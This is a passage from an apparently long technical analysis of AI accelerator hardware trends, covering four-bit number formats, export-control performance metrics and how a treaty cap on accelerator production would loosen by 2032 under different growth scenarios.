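Cooling limits the power per square millimetre, so placing more dies side by side adds heat but also adds area through which to lose it. Ten of Rubin's dies in one flat package would draw 9 kilowatts at 900 watts each, but each die would be no hotter than it is now. The difficulty would be delivering the current and supplying enough water.

Electricity for an accelerator costs much less than the hardware. Running an 1,800-watt accelerator for a year takes about 16 megawatt-hours, or $1,300 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and cooling and power conversion add 10% to 50%. The accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars. Some large customers still run their GPUs below maximum power, because their sites have a fixed amount of power and can do more total work with more GPUs at lower power.

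If production were capped, buyers who could not get more accelerators would want the most throughput from each one, even at poor efficiency. But raising power alone gives only a modest gain. Based on the B200's ratio, doubling the TDP of the same silicon raises throughput about 1.5-fold.

Electricity supply could become the tighter constraint. NVIDIA gives a figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site, so a million would need 2.5 gigawatts. A million ten-die accelerators with the same power per die would need about 12.5 gigawatts, and each further year of production at the cap would add the same demand again.

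Heat is much closer to a hard limit for stacked dies, because every added layer sends more heat through the same area. Two layers at full power already exceed what Rubin's cooling can remove. Etched cooling channels might allow two or three layers. Beyond that, adding compute dies would increase throughput only as fast as the energy per operation fell.

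## Whether narrower number formats can keep raising throughput

Shorter numbers take less energy and less silicon to multiply, so a narrower format can raise an accelerator's throughput without making the package larger or hotter. Lower precision accounted for slightly more than half of the growth in peak dense throughput from the H100 to Rubin. But Rubin already computes with four-bit numbers, and no format can have fewer than one bit. Experiments so far suggest that training will need well over one bit per number.

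### Why shorter numbers are cheaper to multiply

In scientific notation, −3.2 × 10⁵ has a sign, some digits (the mantissa) and an exponent. Floating-point formats store the same three parts in binary. Names such as E4M3 give the bit counts, here four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. BF16 has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits, while FP16 has five and ten. E4M3, a common version of FP8, has a maximum value of 448. The four-bit format on current accelerators, E2M1, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with either sign.

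To multiply two such numbers, a circuit adds the exponents and multiplies the mantissas. The addition takes little circuitry, but the multiplication needs a small circuit for every pair of mantissa bits, including a leading 1 that the format doesn't store. BF16 has 8 × 8 = 64 pairs, E4M3 has 16 and E2M1 has 4. The rest of a Tensor Core shrinks less, partly because it still adds up the products in 32-bit precision, so halving the bits has usually only doubled throughput.

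Circuits built for narrow formats can also do wider arithmetic by splitting each number into pieces and making several passes. NVIDIA gets 200 teraFLOP/s of 64-bit matrix arithmetic from Rubin this way, compared with 33 from the chip's ordinary 64-bit units.

### Rounding a block of numbers to NVFP4

Eight magnitudes cannot cover the range of values in a neural network. Block scaling solves this by giving each small group of numbers its own scale. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a two-level scheme in which every 16 neighbouring numbers share an eight-bit E4M3 scale and the whole grid shares a 32-bit one. The eight-bit scale adds half a bit per number, so NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number.

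Suppose the largest number in a grid is 26.88 and the largest in one block is 1.40.

1. The grid's scale is 6 × 448 ÷ 26.88 = 100, where 6 and 448 are the largest values of E2M1 and E4M3.
2. The block's ideal scale is 1.40 ÷ 6 = 0.233, which would map 1.40 to exactly 6. Multiplied by 100, this is 23.3. E4M3 has only even numbers in that range, so the chip stores 24, and the scale it actually uses is 0.24.
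3. The chip divides each number in the block by 0.24 and rounds the result to the nearest E2M1 value.

| Original | Divided by 0.24 | Stored | Decoded | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 5.83 | 6 | 1.44 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 3.75 | 4 | 0.96 | 7% |
| −0.50 | −2.08 | −2 | −0.48 | 4% |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.24 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

With one scale for the whole grid, 1.40 would become 2.24 and the other four numbers would all become zero.

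MXFP4, an older industry format, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales. If the largest number in a block were 1.60, dividing it by a scale of 0.25 would give 6.4, which is above the format's maximum of 6. The scale would have to be 0.5, which would reduce the largest number to 3.2 and leave the values 4 and 6 unused. In NVIDIA's test with an eight-billion-parameter model and a trillion tokens, the final loss (the model's error in predicting the next token) was about 2.5% higher with MXFP4 than with BF16, and 1.5% higher with NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more training data to reach the same loss as NVFP4.

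### How much recent growth came from precision

| Dense petaFLOP/s | B200 | B300 | Rubin | Rubin ÷ B200 | Rubin ÷ B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| FP8 | 5 | 5 | 17.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| FP4 | 10 | 15 | 35 | 3.5 | 2.3 |

On the 1,200-watt version of the B200, halving the number of bits doubles throughput, so FP4 is four times as fast as BF16. It is six times as fast on the B300 and almost nine times as fast on Rubin.

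Dense throughput in the fastest format rose 17.7-fold, from 1.98 petaFLOP/s on the H100 (FP8) to 35 on Rubin (FP4), while BF16 throughput rose fourfold. Lower precision contributed the remaining factor of 4.4, with a factor of 2 from halving the bits and 2.2 from designing the chip to favour narrow formats.

Since the B200, number formats have raised throughput only because NVIDIA sped up existing ones, as the B200 already had FP4. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* explains that each Rubin Tensor Core takes in twice as many pairs of numbers from a row and column at once, so a multiplication that took four steps on Blackwell takes two. NVIDIA chose to speed up only some formats. Rubin does only 250 trillion operations per second on eight-bit integers, a seventieth of its FP8 rate.

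Rubin's training rating of 35 petaFLOP/s in NVFP4 is for dense computation. Its inference rating of 50 petaFLOP/s depends on what NVIDIA calls adaptive compression, a form of sparsity that skips two near-zero values in every group of four. According to ServeTheHome, NVIDIA claims that most models can use it without changes such as pruning, and that users can turn it on with a setting in the inference software. Skipping half the values should double the peak, but the rating rises only 1.43-fold, so something else in the chip must limit the sparse rate.

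In NVIDIA's own tests, sparse results stayed close to dense ones across several benchmarks, though independent tests would be more convincing. The company's claim of up to five times Blackwell's inference throughput compares a sparse figure of 50 petaflops with Blackwell's dense figure of 10. The gain is 3.5-fold if both figures are dense and 2.5-fold if both are sparse.

### An early estimate that seven or eight bits is best

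A faster format is useful only if models still learn well with it. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off by training 465 small language models, with 30 to 220 million parameters, on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They varied the number of bits from 3 to 12 for the weights, the activations (the values that pass between layers) and the values that attention stores.

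Lower precision affected the loss in much the same way as having fewer parameters. With *P* bits for everything, the fitted rule is roughly

> effective parameters = actual parameters × (1 − e^(−*P*/γ))³

where γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The cube appears because weights, activations and attention each contribute one factor. Kumar and colleagues assumed that the cost of training is proportional to parameters × tokens × bits, and looked for the precision that gives the lowest loss for a fixed cost. The answer was seven to eight bits, regardless of the budget. Below four bits, a model would have to be more than four times as large to keep up.

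They checked these predictions only on small models, of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They also fitted the rule using integer formats, and they rounded numbers in the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, but not in the backward pass, which works out how to correct the weights. In their larger tests, floating-point formats did somewhat better than the rule predicted, most noticeably at four bits. The estimate therefore describes fairly simple rounding, and later researchers have improved on it.

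### Training with four-bit numbers

NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* tested four-bit training at a much larger scale. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The four-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher near the end. The model scored almost the same as the FP8 version on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (62.58% against 62.62%), better on grade-school mathematics (92.3% against 89.1%), and worse on two coding tests, by 2.5 and 3.2 points. NVIDIA suspects that noise explains the coding results.

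Block scaling alone was not enough, because a single very large value sets the scale for its whole block and pushes its neighbours towards zero. NVIDIA therefore spread such values out with a random Hadamard transform, which replaces numbers with scaled sums and differences. For example, the pair 8 and 0 becomes 5.7 and 5.7. Applying the same transform to both inputs of a matrix multiplication leaves the product unchanged.

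NVIDIA also used stochastic rounding for the gradients, the corrections that training computes. A value of 2.2 has an 80% chance of becoming 2 and a 20% chance of becoming 3, so the errors average out. NVIDIA scaled the weights in square blocks so that the forward and backward passes would use the same rounded weights. Removing any of these techniques made the loss worse.

The most careful comparison from 2026 is *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, by Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues at NVIDIA and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. They combined the best parts of several methods and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The final loss was less than 1.2% above BF16 for an eight-billion-parameter model and less than 0.81% above it for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage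 points smaller than with NVIDIA's 2025 method.

When Agrusa and colleagues used four bits in every linear layer (the layers that multiply by weights), training of the eight-billion-parameter model broke down after 300 billion tokens. The same thing happened in NVIDIA's 2025 study. Agrusa and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first.

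*Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extended four-bit arithmetic to attention and to the optimizer, the part of training that updates the weights. Its three-billion-parameter model finished with a loss 0.84% higher than with BF16 and average accuracy 0.1 points lower. It trained on only 64 billion tokens, which is a reason for caution about the result.

The method matters as much as the number of bits. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 160 billion tokens in ten four-bit setups. The final gap ranged from 0.87%, with the last four blocks in BF16, to 6.53%, with MXFP4 and stochastic rounding. Adding a Hadamard transform to the worst setup reduced its gap to 2.11%. The figures come from single batches, so small differences between setups mean little.

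| Four-bit training run | Parameters | Tokens | Compared with | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | just over 1.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, partly active | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | BF16 | 0.87% to 6.53% |
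| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | BF16 | 0.84% |

A better choice of four-bit values might narrow the gap further. The values of E2M1 are unevenly spaced, and *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that rounding to them makes numbers too small on average. For instance, everything between 1.75 and 2.5 rounds to 2, although the middle of that range is 2.125. This shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer. If each multiplication shrank the signal by 0.1%, a hundred in a row would shrink it by about 10%.

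Zhao and colleagues at Ant Group trained models of up to 124 billion parameters with evenly spaced four-bit values, and their results were closer to BF16's than those with E2M1. But the four-bit circuits in current NVIDIA and AMD accelerators are designed for E2M1. New hardware for evenly spaced values would make four-bit training more accurate but not faster.

### What stays at higher precision

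In its 12-billion-parameter run, NVIDIA kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16, mostly at the end of the network. The embeddings (which turn tokens into numbers), the output layer, normalization, the non-linear functions and all the arithmetic within attention stayed in BF16 or 32-bit precision. NVIDIA kept the master copy of the weights, their gradients and the optimizer state in 32 bits.

These exceptions take up a surprising share of the time on a chip that favours narrow formats. Suppose 15% of the matrix arithmetic runs in BF16 and 85% in FP4. Rubin's average speed would be

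> 1 ÷ (0.15 ÷ 4 + 0.85 ÷ 35) ≈ 16 petaFLOP/s

which is less than half of the advertised 35. NVIDIA's FP8 baseline kept only about 5% of its layers in BF16, and the same calculation gives it 15 petaFLOP/s on Rubin. Four-bit training would therefore be only 8% faster than eight-bit training. On the B200, where BF16 is less far behind, the advantage would be 45%.

Developers can avoid most of this loss by running the sensitive layers in FP8, an option NVIDIA also recommends. Rubin's average would then be about 30 petaFLOP/s. However, both NVIDIA's long run and the trillion-token runs of Agrusa and colleagues used BF16 for these layers, so FP8 is less well tested there.

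Operations that never use narrow formats can also become bottlenecks. Attention needs many exponentials, and Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin computes 16-bit exponentials up to four times as fast as the first Blackwell chips, so that this step keeps up with the Tensor Cores.

### Inference at four bits and below

A finished model needs no gradients, so inference tolerates lower precision than training. The simplest approach is to train at high precision and round the weights afterwards. Kumar and colleagues found that the damage from rounding grows exponentially as the number of bits falls, and also grows with the amount of training data per parameter. Past a certain point, more training makes the rounded model worse. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) cites a similar finding by Ouyang and colleagues, that low-bit rounding did little harm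 to larger or undertrained models but greatly reduced the performance of fully trained ones.

This is a problem for small commercial models, which are usually trained on far more data than is optimal for their size. Llama 3's eight-billion-parameter model was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, while about 20 would make the best use of training compute.

Training the model with rounded weights reduces the damage, because the weights adapt to the rounding. According to *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026), the ParetoQ study compared one-bit to four-bit weights in models of up to eight billion parameters. Training at full precision for about 90% of the training budget and then switching to low-bit weights worked best. Models with weights of two bits or fewer needed more tokens before they stopped improving.

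Training with very few bits from the start looks worse. *TernaryLM* (2026) trained a 132-million-parameter model whose weights could only be −1, 0 or 1, which takes about 1.58 bits each. Its perplexity on new text, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, was 58.4, compared with 28.3 for an otherwise identical model with 32-bit weights. Its loss was therefore 22% higher, whereas the gap for the best four-bit runs was about 1%. The 32-bit model had also memorized much of its training data, so a better-trained one would probably have been further ahead. Both models were tiny, though, and a larger ternary model might do better.

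Most of this work narrows only the weights, which saves memory and bandwidth but does not raise FLOP/s. The savings matter for generating text, where the time taken to read weights from memory often limits speed. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits and 4.5 gigabytes in NVFP4, so a chip limited by memory bandwidth could read it 3.6 times as fast. Raising peak throughput also requires narrow activations and circuits for the new format. The narrowest formats NVIDIA lists for Blackwell's Tensor Cores have four bits.

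### Two halvings left

NVIDIA introduced 16-bit hardware in 2016 and FP4 in 2024, halving the number of bits twice in eight years. If each halving doubles throughput, that pace raises throughput by 19% a year. Only two more halvings are possible, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1, and at the same pace the second would arrive in 2032.

The two remaining halvings, to two bits and then to one, would probably also gain less throughput. Sharing one eight-bit scale among 16 numbers adds half a bit to each, so a two-bit format takes 2.5 bits per number and a one-bit format 1.5. Going from NVFP4, which takes 4.5, to one bit would therefore cut the data threefold, not fourfold. Shrinking the multiplier further would save little, because it is already small at four bits and the 32-bit adders would remain. The number of available codes would also fall from 16 to 4 and then to 2.

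The accuracy that narrower formats lose per parameter might not matter if developers can add parameters to compensate. The rule from Kumar and colleagues can be used to estimate how many they would need. With γ set to about 4, it reproduces both of their main results, the optimum at seven to eight bits and the fourfold penalty at four bits. At that value, the model has to grow as follows to keep the same number of effective parameters.

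| Halving | Speed gained | Model size needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 8 bits | 2× | 1.5× |
| 8 to 4 bits | 2× | 2.6× |
| 4 to 2 bits | 2× | 4.1× |
| 2 to 1 bit | 2× | 5.6× |

By this rule, the reply works only for the first halving. After that, the model has to grow by a larger factor than the speed. The larger model also cancels the memory savings, since 4.1 times as many weights at half the size take up about twice the space. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) applies a similar idea to models with very few bits per weight, treating lower precision as a loss of effective parameters that gets steeper as the number of bits falls.

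But the rule is too pessimistic about four bits. In NVIDIA's comparison of MXFP4 and NVFP4, 36% more tokens made up for one percentage point of loss. If that relationship holds more widely, closing Agrusa and colleagues' 1.2% gap would take about 45% more tokens, which requires much less compute than making the model 2.6 times as large.

Even so, the extra tokens would use up much of the gain. On the B200, four-bit training with 15% of the arithmetic in BF16 runs 2.8 times as fast as BF16. Dividing by 1.45 to account for the extra tokens leaves a speedup of 1.9, about what FP8 achieves without them. On Rubin, with the sensitive layers in FP8, the same adjustment leaves about 21 petaFLOP/s, still above FP8's peak of 17.5. Requiring equal loss may be too strict, since benchmark scores barely changed. NVIDIA also found that switching to BF16 for the last part of training closes much of the gap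 in loss.

There is little evidence for the reply below four bits. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* cites the Spectra 1.1 study, which found that ternary models benefit more from more data than from more parameters. Making the model larger is therefore the less effective remedy, and training on more data takes more compute.

### How export controls count narrow formats

US export controls need a single number for accelerators that support many formats. That number is total processing performance, or TPP:

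> TPP = trillions of dense operations per second × bits per number

A chip's TPP is the highest product of throughput and bit width across its number formats. For Rubin, BF16 gives 4,000 × 16 = 64,000, while FP8 (17,500 × 8) and FP4 (35,000 × 4) both give 140,000, so its TPP is 140,000.

| | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 × 16 | 15,800 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 64,000 |
| FP8 × 8 | 15,800 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 140,000 |
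| FP4 × 4 | none | 40,000 | 60,000 | 140,000 |
| TPP | 15,800 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 140,000 |

TPP multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so it does not rise when halving the bits only doubles the speed. The B200 introduced FP4 at twice the speed of FP8, which did not raise its TPP. If Rubin had a two-bit format that ran at 70 petaFLOP/s, its TPP would still be 140,000.

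Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies throughput by bit width, so halving the width raises TPP only if throughput more than doubles. The B300's TPP is 1.5 times the B200's only because its FP4 rate is three times its FP8 rate. From the H100 to Rubin, TPP grew 72% a year, while BF16 throughput grew 42%.

TPP counts a four-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, which is probably too low for training. If 45% more tokens make up for the lost accuracy, the average operation in Agrusa and colleagues' runs did about 70% as much useful work as a BF16 operation. But Rubin's TPP overstates its performance on work that needs 16 bits, where the product of throughput and bit length is only 64,000.

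Rubin's jump in TPP will be hard to repeat. It came from speeding up FP8 and FP4 much more than BF16, and as NVIDIA widens that gap, the layers that still need BF16 will take up a larger share of training time. If later chips keep Rubin's ratios between formats, their TPP will grow only as fast as their BF16 throughput.

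## How fast a production cap would loosen under different growth assumptions

If a treaty capped production at one million accelerators a year, beginning with Rubin in 2026, new compute in 2032 could be anywhere from 1.4 to 21 times the first year's, depending on how much the limits on chips slow growth in compute per accelerator. On a logarithmic scale, half of that uncertainty comes from how many dies manufacturers will put in a package. A treaty could remove that half by counting dies instead of accelerators.

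Even a cap that loosens would slow the growth of AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the total compute of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If compute per chip grows by 36% a year, the number of chips sold must be growing 1.84-fold a year, and capping that number would remove two-thirds of the growth in total compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If compute per chip grows by 69% a year, the cap would remove less than half.

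### Yearly output and the stock in use

With *N* accelerators allowed each year, *c* the compute of each one in the first year (year 0) and *g* the yearly growth, output in year *t* is *N* × *c* × (1 + *g*)^*t*. If every accelerator retires after *L* years, the stock in use at the end of a year is the output of the last *L* years. Adding up those years gives

> stock = *N* × *c* × (1 + *g*)^*t* × (1 − (1 + *g*)^−*L*) ÷ (1 − (1 + *g*)^−1)

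once the cap has been in force for at least *L* years. With growth of 36% and a life of four years, the stock in 2032 (year 6) is 6.33 × 0.708 ÷ 0.265, or about 16.9 times the first year's output.

The table works this out for four growth rates. All amounts are in millions of 2026 accelerators, so the first year's output is 1.

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Output in 2032 | Stock in 2032, no retirement | Stock in 2032, four-year life |
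|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Illustrative | 2.3 | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| 36% | Epoch AI, chips from many makers | 6.3 | 21.1 | 16.9 |
| 60% | Pilz and colleagues, leading supercomputers | 16.8 | 43.1 | 37.9 |
| 69% | Del Sozzo and colleagues, best NVIDIA GPU of each year | 23.3 | 55.6 | 50.1 |

Rubin has 4 petaFLOP/s of dense BF16, so the first year's output is 4 million petaFLOP/s. By 2032, yearly output would be 9 million petaFLOP/s in the slowest case and 93 million in the fastest.

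Retirement does little to limit the stock of compute, because the accelerators that retire are the weakest. It removes 31% of total compute at 15% annual growth and only 10% at 69%. From 2029 on, the number of accelerators in use stays at four million, but their combined compute grows by *g* every year.

Growth may not stay constant. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), a study of whether self-driving cars could do their computing in remote data centres, assumes that GPU progress slows as chip manufacturing matures. It projects a 7-fold gain over the B300 by 2030 and a 56-fold gain by 2040, or growth of 48% a year until 2030 and 23% a year after that. It starts from a growth rate of 64% a year between the A100 and the B300, and takes the B300 to be 3.8 times as fast as the H100. The B300 is only 2.5 times as fast in dense BF16, so the 64% figure probably mixes number formats. At 16 bits, growth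 over the same five years was 52% a year.

### Three scenarios to 2032

The next table calculates growth from its components, starting from Rubin, because a single growth rate doesn't show what would have to happen to reach it. Each entry is the gain over six years, with the yearly rate in brackets.

| | Limits bind | Partial substitution | Trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 1.42 (6%) | 1.59 (8%) | 1.77 (10%) |
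| Dies per package | 1 (still two dies) | 2 (four dies) | 4 (eight dies) |
| Clock and design | 1 | 1.19 (3%) | 1.50 (7%) |
| **Compute at 16 bits** | **1.4 (6%)** | **3.8 (25%)** | **10.6 (48%)** |
| Narrower formats | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| **Compute including narrower formats** | **1.4 (6%)** | **5.1 (31%)** | **21 (66%)** |

The inputs are judgements constrained by the evidence on each limit. The density growth rates cover the range of 6–10% a year that TSMC's plans imply for a whole die. Assuming zero gain from clock speed and design is consistent with BF16 throughput per transistor, which has not risen since the H100. Four dies would require NVIDIA to build the kind of four-die package it reportedly gave up on with Rubin Ultra, and eight would fit in the largest package TSMC plans for 2028.

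For number formats, the middle scenario assumes that half of the work moves to a format twice as fast as today's FP4. That half then takes half the time, so total time falls to 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 of its original value, a 1.33-fold gain in speed. If the trend continues, all of the work moves, which would mean two-bit arithmetic for almost everything by 2032. No training experiment so far suggests that this will work.

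How plausible each scenario is depends partly on heat. If power per die stays constant, 16-bit throughput per watt has to improve as fast as throughput per die, which means 6% a year in the slow scenario, 11% in the middle one and 18% in the fast one. From the H100 to Rubin, it improved by 5–12% a year, depending on Rubin's power setting. The middle scenario is near the top of that range, while the fast one needs a return to quicker efficiency gains or dies that use more power. Once packages hold eight dies, each year's output in the fast scenario would also need about 10 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity at Rubin's power per die.

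The middle scenario requires the fewest unexpected developments. The slow scenario requires NVIDIA to stay at two dies per package for six more years while its supplier offers packages several times as large. The fast scenario requires eight-die packages, two-bit arithmetic and renewed design gains, all by 2032.

### Which assumption matters most

Changing one part of the middle scenario while holding the others fixed shows how much that part contributes to the uncertainty. With no changes, the middle scenario gives a 5.1-fold gain.

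| Part changed | Gain with the slow scenario's value | Gain with the fast scenario's value |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per package | 2.5 | 10.1 |
| Narrower formats | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Clock and design | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| Transistor density | 4.5 | 5.6 |

Transistor density, the subject of most arguments about the end of Moore's law, matters least here. Compute per accelerator after six years would be a quarter higher if density grew 10% a year instead of 6%, but four times higher if each accelerator had eight dies instead of two.

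The two largest sources of uncertainty also depend on the wording of the cap. Because each Rubin has two dies, a limit of two million dies a year would allow the same number of Rubins in 2026 as a limit of one million accelerators, but putting more dies in each package would not loosen it. Similarly, people who care only about 16-bit arithmetic can ignore gains from narrower formats.

| Gain in yearly output by 2032 | Limits bind | Partial substitution | Trend continues |
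|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on accelerators, all formats | 1.4 | 5.1 | 21 |
| Cap on accelerators, 16-bit only | 1.4 | 3.8 | 10.6 |
| Cap on dies, all formats | 1.4 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| Cap on dies, 16-bit only | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

The fast scenario allows 15 times as much compute as the slow one if the treaty caps accelerators and all formats are included, but less than twice as much if it caps dies and only 16-bit arithmetic is counted. In the second case, much of the disagreement about future growth would hardly affect the treaty. A cap on dies would have to specify their size or limit total silicon area instead, because of designs like AMD's.

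Counting only 16-bit arithmetic makes the forecast steadier, but developers can still use faster formats. A 16-bit measure is right if dangerous training needs 16 bits, but recent four-bit training runs suggest that most of that training doesn't.

A cap on the number of accelerators would also count weak and powerful chips equally. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses a very generous production forecast for Huawei of 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's total compute would fall from 5% of NVIDIA's to 2%. A treaty that allowed the United States and China the same number of accelerators would leave China with much less compute, and China would have reason to ask for the cap to be measured in a different unit.

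Even a cap set directly in operations per second could loosen. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The capacity measure accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, so manufacturers under such a cap could still add capacity by selling faster memory and better links.

### Whether past growth would continue under a cap

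All the historical rates come from a market in which manufacturers could sell every accelerator they could make. Nobody has measured how a production cap would change chip design, so its effects have to be inferred from incentives.

A cap on the number of packages would leave manufacturers with spare wafers, so their clearest incentive would be to build larger packages. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the industry would make AI chips with a total area equal to 16 million H100s in 2026. That is enough silicon for one million packages with 16 dies each, far more dies per package than anyone knows how to assemble. One million Rubins use about two million dies of that size. Even if every other part of growth followed the slow scenario, a move to eight dies per package by 2032 would raise compute per accelerator 5.7-fold, or 34% a year.

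Arms control offers a loose parallel. The SALT I treaty of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries went on to deploy missiles with several warheads. The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. A cap on accelerators could likewise limit both packages and dies.

Manufacturers would also stop using their allowance on weaker products. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their total compute doubled because Google was also moving to more powerful chips, so compute per unit rose about 21% in three months. Under a cap, most manufacturers would make this switch at once, so the total compute produced could jump in the first year or two even if the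 best accelerator did not improve.

Lower sales would tend to slow the growth of compute per accelerator, because the industry would have less to spend on research. Dean projected production equal to 25 million H100s in 2026, measured by TPP. A cap of one million Rubins would allow the equivalent of 8.8 million H100s, about a third as much. If the price per unit of compute stayed the same, the industry would lose roughly two-thirds of its revenue.

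But customers would probably pay more. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the launch price of the best NVIDIA GPU rose 22.7% a year from 2007 to 2025. At that rate, revenue from a fixed number of accelerators would rise 3.4-fold in six years, enough to make up for the initial loss. Performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and a shortage could slow or reverse that rise without affecting the chips' performance.

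Designing a new accelerator would remain affordable under a production cap. Dally estimates that designing a GPU takes 3,000 person-years. If each person-year costs $500,000, the total is $1.5 billion, or $1,500 per accelerator if a million are made. New process nodes cost far more, but makers of phone and computer chips help to pay for them. Among node features, the cap would most affect those that mainly benefit AI chips, such as backside power.

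Under a cap on accelerators, manufacturers could sell larger packages within a generation or two, but cuts to research on new nodes would take much longer to affect products. The cap would therefore probably loosen faster than the uncapped trend implies at first, and more slowly later.

### How existing proposals treat better hardware

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put nearly all AI chips under monitoring.

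The treaty's article on chip production lets its Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes in a year. The limit is meant to stop any country from building up enough capacity to leave the treaty and create a dangerous system before others could respond. It should leave room for "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications". The article does not set a number, define how to count chips or adjust the limit for better chips.

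Replacing retired chips could by itself greatly increase total compute. According to the draft's notes, AI chips last only a few years. If each chip lasts four years and its replacement is four years newer, one-for-one replacement multiplies total compute by 1.7 if compute per chip grows 15% a year, by 3.4 at 36% and by 8.2 at 69%. At 36% growth, manufacturers would need to make only 29 new chips to match the compute of every 100 that retire.

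Scher and colleagues address hardware progress in a separate article of their draft treaty, which restricts research on making AI chips and on designing "more performant or more efficient AI chips". They reason that efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide. If the treaty banned this research outright and countries complied, *g* would fall towards zero once manufacturers ran out of finished designs. But the draft also lets regulators classify restricted research as "controlled", so it may continue under monitoring. Phone chip development could also keep improving the transistors that AI chips later use.

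The draft defines an AI chip as an integrated circuit, which could mean a die or a whole package. If it means a die, a production limit would count every die, so larger packages would not loosen it. If it means a package, an eight-die accelerator would be a higher-performance chip, and the research article would cover its design. Either definition would keep larger packages from loosening the limit, provided that the production and research articles use the same one.

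Elsewhere, the draft measures capacity in H100-equivalents, defined as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second or a TPP of 15,840. The two definitions agree for the H100, but one Rubin equals 4.0 H100s by 16-bit speed and 8.8 by TPP. The draft requires monitoring for any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, measured by total TPP. An owner could therefore keep one Rubin unmonitored but not two, whereas a 16-bit measure would allow three. A production limit set in H100-equivalents would not loosen as chips improved, apart from such differences between number formats.

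How far a production cap loosens also depends on the procedure for changing it. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately tighten the limits on training runs and cluster size for 30 days, but not the limits on production. The Executive Council would have to change those, and it needs consensus between the United States and China. A limit on the number of chips would therefore loosen every year unless both countries agreed to lower it.

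*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would make cuts easier because its 15-member council decides most questions by majority vote. The text describes its numerical limits as guesses that need more study. Its notes on chip production mention the option of banning all new AI chips if monitoring proves impossible. Better chip designs could not loosen such a ban, because no new AI chips would be made, but the world would lose the benefits of those chips.

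AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of how AI might develop over the following years, includes no production cap. Dean's hardware forecast for it assumes that chips become 1.35 times as efficient each year and that production grows 1.65-fold, for a total of about 2.25-fold. The 35% understates how fast a cap on accelerators would loosen, because it measures compute per area of silicon and Dean counts larger packages as part of production. For a whole accelerator, the forecast was a sixfold gain in 16-bit throughput over the three years from the H100 to Rubin, or 82% a year.

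Rubin did not match Dean's forecast that compute per area would rise 2.5-fold from the H100. At 16 bits, throughput per die has only doubled, but TPP per die has risen 4.4-fold. The forecast was too high by one measure and too low by the other, so it would be hard to settle whether a treaty based on it had used the right rate.

### The cost of guessing wrong

Suppose negotiators want to hold yearly output at the 2026 level. They have to cut the limit by as much as they expect accelerators to improve, so a limit of one million would fall to 432,000 by 2032 if they expect 15% growth, to 158,000 at 36% and to 43,000 at 69%. If they guess wrong, actual output differs from the intended level by a factor of

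> ((1 + actual growth) ÷ (1 + assumed growth))^years

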